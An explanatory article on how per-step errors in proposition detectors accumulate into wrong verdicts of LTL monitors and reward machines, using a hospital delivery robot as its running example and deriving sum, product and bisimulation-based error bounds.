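# How errors in detecting propositions accumulate into the probability of violating a temporal-logic specification

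## Temporal rules, automata and the detectors that feed them

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how facts may follow one another in time. The best known in computing is linear temporal logic (LTL), which dates to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli and was first used to specify concurrent programs. Researchers in robotics and machine learning now also use it to specify what an agent should achieve and what it must avoid. A rule might require the agent to visit certain rooms in order, never enter another, or wait until someone gives permission. A computer can translate such a rule into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a description of each step of a run and tracks whether the rule still holds.

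The automaton makes no mistakes, but its input may contain some. In practice, a sensor, an image classifier or a language model has to decide at every step whether the light is red, or whether a nurse just gave permission. The verdict on a long run depends on thousands of these decisions, and a single wrong one can reverse it.

### The operators

An atomic proposition is a basic statement about the current step that is either true or false, such as "the robot is in the ward". The labelling function maps what happens at a step, without error, to the set of propositions that hold there. The true trace of a run is the sequence of these sets, one per step.

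LTL combines propositions with the ordinary connectives (not, and, or) and with operators that look along the trace. Pnueli's version concerns traces that never end. Real runs do end, and in 2013 De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, worked out what the same formulas mean when they do. On a trace with steps 1 to T, where T is the horizon, the operators have these meanings at step t:

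- X φ ("next"): step t+1 exists, and φ holds there.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds at some step from t to T.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds at every step from t to T.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some step s from t to T, and φ holds at every step from t up to the one before s.

A trace satisfies a rule if the rule holds at step 1.

On a finite trace, X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is, because there is no next step. "Always eventually φ" means that φ keeps recurring on an infinite trace, but on a finite one it means only that φ holds at the last step, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out. "Until" is also stricter than the English word, because φ U ψ is true only if ψ eventually happens. If "stay out of the ward until permitted" is translated literally with U, a robot that waits in the corridor all day without getting permission has broken the rule.

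The release operator, R, removes that demand. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses a finite-trace semantics in which φ R ψ requires ψ to hold up to and including the first step at which φ holds. If φ never holds, ψ must hold to the end of the trace.

### A hospital robot and its two automata

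Consider a robot that carries medicines around a hospital. Three propositions describe each step: *zone* (the robot is in the patient zone), *ward* (the robot is in the ward) and *permit* (a member of staff gives permission at this step). *Permit* is a momentary event. It holds at the step where someone gives permission and not afterwards, so the automaton has to remember it. The robot has two rules:

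- The zone rule: G ¬zone. Never enter the patient zone.
- The ward rule: permit R ¬ward. Stay out of the ward until someone gives permission, and enter at a later step if at all.

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that determines the next state from the current state and the set of propositions just read. The automaton for the zone rule has two states, "clear" and "violated". It starts in "clear" and stays there until it reads a set that contains *zone*, which moves it to "violated". "Violated" is an absorbing state, meaning that the automaton never leaves it.

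The ward rule needs three states. The automaton starts in "waiting". A set that contains *ward* moves it to "violated", a set that contains *permit* but not *ward* moves it to "permitted", and a set with neither leaves it in "waiting". Both "violated" and "permitted" are absorbing, so the robot cannot break this rule once permission has come.

Absorbing states correspond to permanent verdicts. Winkler and colleagues classify the states of a rule's automaton by which accepting and non-accepting states it can still reach. In each state, the rule is permanently satisfied, permanently violated, currently satisfied or currently violated, where "permanently" means that no continuation of the run can change the verdict. The rule is currently satisfied in "clear" and "waiting", permanently satisfied in "permitted", and permanently violated in "violated". With U in place of R, "waiting" would be a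 current violation, because permission would still be required. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, instead use three values (true, false and inconclusive). One of their examples, that nothing bad may happen before a program calls its initialisation function, has almost the same form as the ward rule. Their monitors report a violation at the earliest step from which no continuation could satisfy the specification.

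A single automaton can also check both rules. It needs only three states: "clear and waiting", "clear and permitted" and "violated". The "clear and permitted" state is no longer absorbing, because a robot with permission for the ward can still stray into the patient zone.

In the worst case, the number of states in the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule, and Winkler and colleagues found that automaton construction timed out on many of their large formulas. Rules that people write by hand usually produce smaller automata. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a well-known collection of specification patterns, and nearly all of them had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

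### Six steps, with one wrong label

The detector takes the place of the labelling function, but it can make errors. It may be a sensor, a task-specific classifier or, as in the auditing experiments of *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), a language model. The detected trace is the sequence of proposition sets that the detector outputs. The same automaton can read the true trace or the detected trace, and the state it reaches is called the true automaton state in the first case and the detected automaton state in the second.

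Suppose a nurse says "go ahead" to a colleague, and the robot's speech recogniser takes the words as meant for the robot. Two steps later, the robot goes into the ward without permission. The table shows the state of the ward automaton after each step of the run.

| Step | What happens | True set | True state | Detected set | Detected state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot leaves the pharmacy | empty | waiting | empty | waiting |
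| 2 | Nurse speaks to a colleague | empty | waiting | permit | permitted |
| 3 | Robot stops at the ward door | empty | waiting | empty | permitted |
| 4 | Robot enters the ward | ward | violated | ward | permitted |
| 5 | Robot unloads at the desk | ward | violated | ward | permitted |
| 6 | Robot returns to the corridor | empty | violated | empty | permitted |

The zone automaton stays in "clear" on both traces. The detector made three judgements at each of the six steps and got seventeen of the eighteen right. Even so, the ward automaton was in the wrong state after five of the six steps, and the two traces ended with opposite verdicts. The detector was correct again from step 3 onwards, but the automaton receiving its readings was already in the wrong state. The simplest way to use a detector is to feed its output to the automaton as if it were true. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy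 and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness of this method, which is that each predicted state depends on the one before, so an error passes into later predictions.

The table doesn't show why the robot went in. If the automaton only monitors the run, the robot would have entered anyway, and the recogniser's error only hid the violation. If the robot's controller checks the detected state before it opens the door, the misheard "go ahead" caused the violation.

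### Reward machines

Automata of this kind can also define an agent's objective. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and researchers usually model its setting as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. These probabilities and rewards don't depend on how the agent reached its current state.

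That second condition is hard for temporal rules to meet. Whether the robot deserves a penalty for being in the ward depends on whether someone gave permission earlier, and its current position does not contain that information. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) use an automaton to store it. In its simple form, a reward machine is a finite automaton over sets of propositions with a numerical reward on every transition. Their running example is a grid-shaped office where an agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the agent picks up the coffee. It then gives a reward of 1 if the agent reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration at any point ends the episode with no reward. The same construction would turn the three-state automaton for the hospital robot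 into a reward machine, say with a reward of −1 on each transition into "violated".

The reward then depends on the history of the run only through the machine's state. An agent that observes both its surroundings and that state faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard learning algorithms apply.

All of this assumes correct input. Toro Icarte and colleagues define the input at each step as the set of propositions that are currently true, which a labelling function produces from the previous state, the action and the resulting state. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) note that most methods for learning reward machines from experience make the same assumption. Their paper replaces the perfect labelling function with a noisy one.

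### Error rates for one step

A detector's false-positive rate α is the probability that it reports a proposition at a step where the proposition is false. Its false-negative rate β is the probability that it fails to report the proposition at a step where the proposition is true. Parac and colleagues describe their sensors by specificity, 1 − α, and sensitivity, 1 − β, which are the usual terms in medical testing.

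Each proposition has its own pair of rates, which can differ widely between propositions. In one experiment, Parac and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on data from 1,000 random episodes to detect the eight propositions of the office grid. The average F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.95 for the mail to 0.59 for the decorations.

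The per-step error rate ε is the probability that the whole reported set differs from the true set at a step. It follows from the separate rates in two moves. Let e_i be the probability that the detector is wrong about proposition i at a given step, and let q_i be the probability that the proposition is true there. Then

e_i = α_i (1 − q_i) + β_i q_i,

which is never more than the larger of α_i and β_i. The reported set is wrong exactly when the detector is wrong about at least one proposition, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So

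ε ≤ e_1 + e_2 + … + e_k

for k propositions, whether or not the errors are independent. With three propositions and an error probability of 1% on each, ε is at most 3%. It equals 3% if the errors never coincide, 2.97% if they are independent, and 1% if they always strike together, as they might when the camera is simply covered. For small rates the sum is therefore close to the truth unless the errors tend to come in clusters.

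A detector can have a low ε and still be poor if the proposition is rare. If *permit* holds at one step in 500 and the recogniser has α = 1% and β = 30%, its error probability on *permit* is about 1.06%, almost all of it from false positives, even though it misses 30% of permissions. A recogniser that never reported permission would have an error probability of 0.2%. α is also not the probability that a particular report is false. In the office grid, where coffee is available in 2 of 108 cells, Parac and colleagues calculate that a report of coffee from a sensor with α = β = 1% is correct only about 65% of the time. This kind of reasoning belongs with methods for tracking beliefs.

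### Four probabilities for a whole run

Over a whole run there are two verdicts, one on the true trace and one on the detected trace, and several probabilities that people could reasonably call "the chance of a violation". Imagine 1,000 runs of the hospital robot with these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Violation reported | No violation reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule truly violated** | 14 | 6 | 20 |
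| **Rule truly kept** | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| **Total** | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

The *true violation probability* is the probability that the true trace breaks the rule, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. This is the one that matters to the patients. The *reported violation probability* is the probability that the detected trace breaks the rule, here 6.3%. It is the only one of the four that an operator can estimate by counting log entries.

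A *verdict error* is the event that the two traces of the same run receive different verdicts. It covers the 6 missed violations and the 49 false alarms, so its probability is 5.5%. The *probability of a true violation given that none was reported* is 6 out of 937, or about 0.64%. This is the relevant number for someone whose log reports no violation. It is easy to confuse with the probability that a true violation goes unreported, which is 6 out of 20, or 30%.

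The reported probability of violation minus the true one always equals the probability of a false alarm minus the probability of a missed violation (0.049 − 0.006 = 0.043 in the example), so the gap cannot exceed the probability of a verdict error. A small gap is only weak evidence that a monitor works, because false alarms and misses can cancel. Suppose the detector missed all 20 violations and raised 20 false alarms elsewhere. The true and reported probabilities would both be 2%, but every reported violation would be wrong, and a clean log would leave a 2.04% chance of a violation, slightly more than the 2% chance with no detector.

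The fourth quantity is at most the probability of a verdict error divided by the share of runs with no reported violation. In the example, this limit is 5.9%, about nine times the actual figure, because most of the verdict errors are false alarms.

None of the four is the same as ε. A verdict error requires at least one wrong set in the run, which becomes more likely as the horizon grows, but many wrong sets do not change the verdict.

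### Random worlds and unreliable detectors

Some papers attach probabilities to propositions to represent uncertainty about the environment rather than detection errors. In *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011) model robots that cannot know in advance what they will find, such as whether a road is congested, a parking space is taken or an upload station is busy. Each proposition has a probability of being true at each location, and its truth value is drawn independently on every visit. When the robot arrives, it learns without error which propositions hold.

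In *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints*, Guo and Zavlanos (2017) call such a model a probabilistically labelled Markov decision process. It adds a function p_L(x, ℓ) to the usual ingredients, giving the probability that exactly the set ℓ of propositions holds when the robot is in state x. They assume that the robot can fully observe its current state and label. Their "risk", the probability that a run fails to satisfy the rule, is therefore the true violation probability, though for infinite runs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to an agent that starts without knowing any of the probabilities and has to learn by trial. That agent also always knows which propositions hold at the current step.

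In all three models the detected trace equals the true trace, so the probability of a verdict error is zero. A small variation on the hospital robot example shows the difference. Staff sometimes park a bed in a corridor, which makes the corridor part of the patient zone while the bed is there. The robot drives through the corridor three times.

In the first hospital, there is a bed on one visit in ten, independently each time, and the camera always recognises it. The probability that the robot violates the zone rule is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The reported probability is the same, and every verdict is correct. In the second hospital, there is never a bed, but the camera reports one by mistake on one visit in ten, again independently. The reported violation probability is still 27.1%, but the true probability is zero, so 27.1% of runs end in a wrong verdict. The detected traces from the two hospitals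 have the same distribution, so nobody could distinguish the hospitals from any number of logs without also checking the corridor.

Better planning helps in the first hospital because the robot can choose a corridor with fewer beds. In the second hospital, the robot needs a better camera, since a detour would lengthen the delivery without helping.

The terms used in published papers blur this distinction. Ding and colleagues describe the robot's *observation* of properties as probabilistic, although their examples concern facts about roads and parking spaces, and in 2011 they listed control with an imperfectly observed state as an open problem. Parac and colleagues discuss the model of Hasanbeig and colleagues under the heading of label uncertainty. Li and colleagues mention Ding's random propositions in the same passage as work on uncertain labelling functions, though their own model strictly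 separates the true labelling function from the fallible device that estimates it.

When the world is random and the detector is also unreliable, the probability that ℓ is the true set and m is the reported set is p_L(x, ℓ) multiplied by the probability that the detector reports m when ℓ holds. A paper that gives only one probability per proposition has usually left out one of these two factors. The reader can tell which from the paper's assumption about what the agent can observe at the current step.

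## How error bounds grow with the number of steps

In the six-step hospital run, a single misheard "go ahead" reversed the verdict on the ward rule. A verdict can be wrong only if there is at least one such detection error, so the probability of a wrong verdict is at most the probability of at least one detection error. This bound holds for every rule and any number of steps.

### The sum bound and the product bound

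Let E_t be the event that the reported set differs from the true set at step t. The sum bound takes four lines:

1. The automaton is deterministic. If it reads the same T sets twice, it ends in the same state and gives the same verdict.
2. A verdict error therefore requires at least one of E_1, …, E_T, so P(verdict error) ≤ P(E_1 or E_2 or … or E_T).
3. The sum rule that bounded ε for several propositions also applies to several steps, so P(verdict error) ≤ P(E_1) + … + P(E_T).
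4. Each term is at most ε, so P(verdict error) ≤ Tε.

The bound holds however errors at different steps are related. It doesn't depend on the size of the automaton either, so a rule with a million states has the same bound as the two-state zone rule. The sum in line 3 is the expected number of steps with a wrong set, so an average error rate over the run is enough to compute it.

The product bound is tighter but requires a stronger assumption. Suppose that, at every step, the probability of an error is at most ε given that all earlier sets were correct. The probability that the detector gets through step 1 is then at least 1 − ε, the probability that it gets through steps 1 and 2 is at least (1 − ε)², and so on up to (1 − ε)^T. Hence

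P(verdict error) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

Independent errors satisfy this assumption, as do some dependent ones. The detector's behaviour after its first error doesn't affect the bound, which already counts any run with an error as a failure.

An error rate of ε at every step is not enough to justify the product bound. A detector that makes exactly one error in every run of 1,000 steps, at a random position, has an error rate of 0.001 at each step. The product bound would put the probability of an error during the run at 63%, but every run contains one. The bound fails because an error becomes more likely the longer the detector goes without one, and is certain after 999 correct steps. The sum bound gives 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which is correct. Real detectors more often make their errors in clusters, and then both bounds tend to be too pessimistic.

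The table gives the product bound for several error rates.

| Per-step error rate ε | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.000001 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The entries depend almost entirely on Tε, because the product bound, 1 − (1 − ε)^T, is close to 1 − e^(−Tε) when ε is small. The two bounds nearly agree while Tε is well below 1. At ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the sum bound is 100%, which is uninformative, while the product bound is 63%. The product bound passes 50% after about 0.69/ε steps, or 693 steps at this error rate.

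A robot that reads its detectors once a second takes 1,000 steps in under 17 minutes and 10,000 in under three hours. Keeping the bound to 1% over 10,000 steps requires an ε of about one in a million. The detector would then report a wrong set of propositions about once every eleven and a half days. If ε is divided equally among three propositions, each can have an error probability of only about one in three million.

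### Wrong verdicts and changed behaviour

So far we have compared two verdicts on the same run, which is the right comparison for a monitor. The bound also applies to the gap between the reported and true violation probabilities.

When the robot acts on its labels, we can also compare how often it actually breaks the rule with how often it would do so if its labels were perfect. The robot with perfect labels may end up in different places, so there is no single run on which to compare verdicts. The same bound still holds for the increase in the probability of violation, and the proof uses the same random outcomes for both robots.

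Both robots follow the same policy, a fixed way of choosing the next action from everything received so far. One receives the true sets and the other receives the detector's sets. Before the run, we draw the random numbers that the surroundings and the policy will need at each step, and use the same list for both robots. Each robot, considered on its own, still behaves as it would with fresh random numbers, so its violation probability doesn't change.

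Both robots start in the same state. Until the detector makes an error, they receive the same information and choose the same action, and the shared random numbers take them to the same next state. If the detector gets every set right, the two true traces are therefore identical, and either both robots break the rule or neither does. Their violation probabilities thus differ by at most the probability of at least one error, which is at most Tε, or 1 − (1 − ε)^T under the assumption of the product bound. An error at step T comes too late to affect any action within the horizon, so T − 1 could replace T in both expressions.

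*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) contains a proof of this kind for two policies that choose different actions with probability at most d in any state. When both run on the same random seed, the probability that they have disagreed before step t is at most 1 − (1 − d)^t. The same argument applies to the robot, where the difference comes from the labels the policy receives.

The proof compares one policy under two sources of labels, so it does not cover a robot that learned a different policy by training on perfect labels. The product bound requires ε to hold only in the situations the robot would meet with perfect labels, because until the first error it behaves exactly as it would with those labels. After an error, the robot may reach situations where the detector is far less accurate, but the bound already counts that run as a failure.

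The two comparisons have the same bound but can give different results. Suppose a misheard permission sends the robot towards the ward through the patient zone, and the camera correctly reports *zone*. The verdict on the zone rule is correct, but with perfect labels the robot would have stayed in the corridor. In the opposite case, the camera falsely reports *zone* on the last step of a safe run, which makes the verdict wrong but doesn't change the robot's behaviour.

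### Models with slightly different probabilities

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) gives the same bound in a more general result about labelled Markov chains. Each state in such a chain has a set of propositions and a probability for each possible next state. Unlike a Markov decision process, the chain has no actions to choose. A robot with a fixed policy can be modelled this way if its memory counts as part of the state.

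Their theorem connects two ways of measuring how close such models are. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. For example, the distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.1.

ε-bisimulation concerns single steps. It is a symmetric relation between states that meets two conditions for every related pair s and t:

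- s and t have the same set of propositions.
- For every set A of states, if s moves into A with probability p, then t moves to a state related to some member of A with probability at least p − ε.

Two states are ε-bisimilar if some such relation pairs them. Each can then match the other's next transition, with a shortfall in probability of at most ε, and reach a state from which the matching can continue.

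Bian and Abate proved that if two states are ε-bisimilar, the total variation distance between their distributions over traces of length k + 1 is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. The exponent is k because a trace of length k + 1 involves k transitions. If a trace of this length is enough to decide whether a rule is violated, the violating traces form a set, so the probability of violation from the two states differs by at most the same amount. They also interpret total variation through a game in which a fair coin decides which of the two states produces a trace. The best guesser who sees only the trace identifies the state with probability 1/2 plus half the total variation.

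The theorem can be applied to a detector by comparing a chain that produces the true sets with one that produces the detected sets, assuming that the detector's errors depend only on the robot's current situation. The comparison pairs each state of the true chain with the state of the detected chain that has the same robot situation and the correct label. At each step, the detected chain leaves these pairs with probability at most ε. If the first label is correct, the starting states are therefore ε-bisimilar, and the theorem bounds the difference between the true and reported violation probabilities.

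A total variation bound does not limit the probability of a verdict error. Total variation compares the distributions of true and detected traces but ignores which true trace goes with which detected trace, so missed violations and false alarms can cancel. The four-line argument covers verdict errors because it works on one run at a time.

### What it means that the bound is tight

Bian and Abate also proved that no smaller expression in ε and k holds in general. Their example has two states with the same label. The first always returns to itself. The second returns to itself with probability 1 − ε and otherwise moves to a state labelled *a*. The two states are ε-bisimilar, but the first never reaches *a*, while the second reaches it within k steps with probability exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^k.

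In the hospital version, a robot never enters the patient zone, but its camera falsely reports *zone* with probability ε at each step, independently. The true violation probability is zero, while the reported probability over T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With ε = 0.001, 63% of 1,000-step runs end in a false alarm. The reported probability gets this high because one false report is enough to reach the absorbing state "violated".

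The bound is tight because some chain and some rule attain it, but the error probability for a particular rule may be far below it. For example, "always eventually φ" on a finite trace depends only on whether φ holds at the last step, so its verdict error probability is at most ε even after a million steps. For many other rules, too, most errors don't change the verdict.

Two models can also be much closer than the bound suggests. Bian and Abate describe two states that both produce the traces *a*, *a*, *b* and *a*, *a*, *c* with probability one half each, so the total variation between their trace distributions is zero. The first transition determines whether the trace ends in *b* or *c* from one state, and the second transition determines it from the other. Because of this difference, the states are not ε-bisimilar for any ε below 1/2, and with ε = 1/2 the theorem only limits the total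 variation to 75%.

The gap was smaller in their case study, which modelled the weather at a holiday resort with rain and a continuous humidity level. They approximated humidity by 1,000 discrete levels. For the probability of two consecutive rainy days in the next three, the approximate model gave 0.365437, with an error guaranteed to be at most 0.003. The exact value was 0.365845, so the actual error was about a seventh of that bound.

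The per-step definition has to be this strict. Several earlier papers used a looser one, which compares only the probabilities of moving into sets that contain every state related to any of their members. If each state in a row is related to its neighbours, any such set contains either the whole row or none of it. Bian and Abate used a row like this, in which the states' probabilities of moving to *a* rise from 0 to 1 in increments of at most ε, to construct two related states, one of which is certain to reach *a* within two steps while the other cannot. The construction works for every ε above zero.

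*Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to chains that change state at random times, so that the number of steps before a deadline is also random. If steps occur independently at an average rate of q per second, averaging the product bound over the number of steps gives 1 − e^(−qtε) after t seconds. With q = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is again 63% after 1,000 seconds.

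### Runs without a time limit

For any fixed ε above zero, 1 − (1 − ε)^T approaches 1 as T grows, and a bound of 1 is uninformative because it holds for any detector. The sum bound stays below 1 on an endless run only if the error rates at all steps add up to less than 1. The rates would have to shrink toward zero as the run continues, and detectors don't normally improve that way.

For some rules, the true error probability also goes to 1 as the number of steps grows. The camera with a constant rate of false alarms will eventually report a violation, however rare the alarms are. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which three states are all ε-bisimilar to one another but have probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1 of ever reaching a goal, for every ε > 0.

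The trouble comes from pairing a state that can reach the goal with one that never can. Spork and colleagues remove it by giving a separate label to exactly those states from which the goal is out of reach. Related states must have the same label, so a dead end can no longer pass for a state with a small chance of success. Under this condition, if s and t are ε-bisimilar,

|P_s(goal is ever reached) − P_t(goal is ever reached)| ≤ ε · E_s(N),

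where N is the number of steps from s until the run reaches either the goal or a dead end, and E_s(N) is its expected value. The horizon has disappeared, and the expected time to a decision has taken its place.

They credit the inequality to earlier work in control theory and add an example in which it is exact. One state reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 1/2 − ε/p, and both take 1/p steps on average to reach an outcome. With p = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the probabilities are 50% and 40%, so their difference equals the bound of 0.001 × 100, or 10 percentage points.

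The control-theory version covers every property that a deterministic finite automaton can recognise, not only reaching a goal. As part of this work, *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement* (Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate, 2017) deals with systems that have a continuum of states. Earlier work by the same researchers handled safety rules with a time limit. The 2017 paper combines the approximate model with the rule's automaton to handle "co-safe" rules without a time limit. Any run that satisfies a co-safe rule does so after finitely many steps. A controller designed on the approximate model then has a guaranteed minimum probability of satisfying the rule on the original system.

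A similar argument works for label errors. Let N now be the step at which the true automaton enters an absorbing state. If the detector makes no error up to and including step N, the detected automaton enters the same absorbing state, and later errors cannot change either verdict. A verdict error therefore requires a wrong set at or before step N. If the probability of an error at each step is at most ε whatever has happened before, the expected number of wrong sets up to step N is at most ε · E(N), and so

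P(verdict error) ≤ ε · E(N).

If a robot following the ward rule waits for permission, and permission arrives after 200 steps on average, then ε = 0.001 gives a bound of 20%, regardless of how long the robot's shift lasts. For the zone rule, the inequality gives no useful bound on an endless run, because a robot that keeps the rule stays in "clear" forever, which makes N infinite.

### Learning objectives that never end

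Even with a perfect detector, infinite runs also create a difficulty for learning that concerns small changes in the environment's transition probabilities.

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked which LTL objectives an agent can learn with a finite-sample guarantee. Their standard was "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which the user chooses a tolerance and a failure probability. In every environment, the algorithm must produce a policy within the tolerance of the best one, and the probability of failing must not exceed the one chosen. The number of samples it needs may depend only on these two numbers, the size of the problem and the objective.

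They proved that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of initial steps always determines whether it holds. "Eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the zone" are not finitary on infinite traces. A rule judged over a fixed horizon T is finitary, so the impossibility result does not apply to runs with a known end.

Their illustration starts in a state with two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and both otherwise leave the agent where it is. Repeating the first action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, and repeating the second never reaches it, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can only guess until it has seen one exit from the starting state, and the probability of seeing an exit in N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N.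 This has the same form as the product bound, with the probability of an exit in place of the probability of a detection error.

Yang and colleagues show that keeping the failure probability at 10% requires at least log(0.2)/log(1 − p) samples, which is about 1,600 when p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Because p can be arbitrarily small and the agent doesn't know it, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough. In experiments with existing algorithms, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 and found that the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply.

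In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently reached the impossibility result for safety rules and traced it to a lack of robustness. In one of their examples, the best policy satisfies a safety rule with probability 1. If the transition probabilities change at all, however slightly, the best policy for the changed model satisfies the rule in the original model with probability 0.

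Two parking bays where the robot could wait forever illustrate their proof. One bay is always safe. In the other, staff have a one-in-a-million chance at each step of declaring the bay part of the patient zone. If the robot tests the bays for 100,000 steps in total, it has at least a 90% chance of seeing no difference between them. But if it waits forever, a violation is certain unless it chose the safe bay.

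Rewards are less sensitive to small errors when the agent discounts rewards, which means reducing the weight of each successive step by a constant factor. The steps at which a rare transition is likely to occur then hardly count. Alur and colleagues note that a small change in the transition probabilities therefore reduces the reward only slightly. The proof in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* also relies on discounting to keep its error finite on endless runs.

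These theorems assume that every label is correct. Yang and colleagues take the labelling function as given, and Alur and colleagues count two models as close only if their labelling functions are identical. More experience of the building would help the robot choose between the bays, but it would not correct a camera that labels an empty corridor as a patient zone.

The impossibility result still holds, but *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) lists guarantees that are possible if the user knows something about the environment, such as its smallest non-zero transition probability. The paper's own algorithm tries successively smaller values for that number. In stage k it assumes a value of 1/2^k and searches for a policy within 1/2^k of the best, with a failure probability of 1/2^k. Eventually the assumed value is small enough and the tolerance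 is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy the algorithm finds is optimal. That stage depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the user cannot tell when the algorithm has reached it.

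## Which detection errors change the verdict

The product bound counts a run as a failure as soon as the detector makes one error, which is far too pessimistic for many rules. A wrong set of propositions changes the verdict only if it takes the automaton to a different state than the correct set would have, and the difference lasts until somebody reads the verdict.

Suppose a nurse gives the robot permission, and ten steps later the speech recogniser reports a "go ahead" that nobody gave. The ward automaton is already in the absorbing state "permitted", so the error has no effect. If the false report instead comes ten steps before the real permission, the detected state is wrong until the nurse speaks and the true automaton also moves to "permitted". The error changes the verdict only if the robot enters the ward during those ten steps.

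The bound therefore overstates the risk by an amount that depends on the rule. The formulas below for the five rules assume that errors are independent across steps and propositions, and that the detector only monitors the run.

### Rules that one report can decide

The zone rule is the case in which the product bound is exact: if the robot never enters the zone, the probability of a false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^T. If it spends m steps in the zone, the camera misses all of them with probability β^m. The detected trace shows no violation only if the camera also makes no false report in the other T − m steps, which gives

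P(no alarm, given m steps in the zone) = β^m (1 − α)^(T − m).

The chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the run, while the chance of missing a violation entirely shrinks the longer the violation lasts. An α of 0.001 is enough to produce the 63% chance of a false alarm seen earlier, whereas a camera with β = 30% misses every step of a five-step violation only 0.24% of the time. The 0.24% figure depends heavily on the misses being independent. If a cupboard blocks the camera's view, the camera will probably miss all five steps.

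The specification "eventually goal", or F goal, has the same automaton with the verdicts exchanged. A single report of *goal* moves it permanently from "searching" to "completed". If the robot never reaches the goal, the detected trace still satisfies the specification with probability 1 − (1 − α)^T. If the robot spends m of the T steps at the goal, the detected trace violates the specification with probability β^m (1 − α)^(T − m).

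The formulas are the same, but false positives are now the dangerous errors. A false report of *zone* wastes someone's time, while a false report of *delivered* hides that a patient didn't get the medicine.

### Waiting for permission

The ward rule, permit R ¬ward, involves two detectors. Take the case where the ward camera is perfect and only the speech recogniser makes errors. If the robot first enters the ward at step n without permission, the monitor misses the violation whenever the recogniser has reported a permission at any earlier step:

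P(missed violation) = 1 − (1 − α_permit)^(n − 1).

With α_permit = 1% and an entry after 60 steps of waiting, the probability of at least one error in detecting `permit` is 45%. Waiting longer makes the monitor less reliable because each step in the corridor is another chance for a detection error.

If staff did give permission, at j separate steps before the robot entered, a false alarm requires the recogniser to miss all of them and to report no permission at the other steps:

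P(false alarm) = β_permit^j (1 − α_permit)^(n − 1 − j).

For a recogniser with β = 30%, asking staff to repeat the permission three times brings this below 2.7%.

Now suppose the recogniser is perfect but the ward camera makes false reports. These reports matter only while the robot is waiting for permission. If permission comes at step s and the robot obeys the rule, the false-alarm probability is 1 − (1 − α_ward)^s. With α_ward = 0.001 and permission at step 60, this is 5.8%, however long the shift lasts. The earlier bound based on the expected time to a decision gives 6%.

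### Requests and recurring goals

The formula G(request → F answer) means "every request is answered". Its automaton has two states, "settled" and "open", and neither is absorbing. A set of propositions containing *answer* leads to "settled", a set containing *request* but not *answer* leads to "open", and any other set leaves the state unchanged. A finite run satisfies the formula if it ends in "settled".

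The verdict can be wrong only if the detector errs at or after the last true event. Suppose that event was an answer, followed by k quiet steps. The detected automaton can end in "open" only if the detector missed the answer or reported a false request afterwards, so the probability of a false alarm is at most β_answer + k α_request. If the last event was an unanswered request, followed by k quiet steps, the probability of missing the violation is at most β_request + (k + 1) α_answer, since a false answer at the step of the request would also cause a miss. Neither bound depends on the length of the run. With β = 5%, α = 0.1% and k = 20, both are about 7%.

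This advantage disappears if no request or answer occurs for thousands of steps, because the detected state then depends only on whether the latest false report was a request or an answer. If the false-positive rates are equal, the two verdicts are about equally likely.

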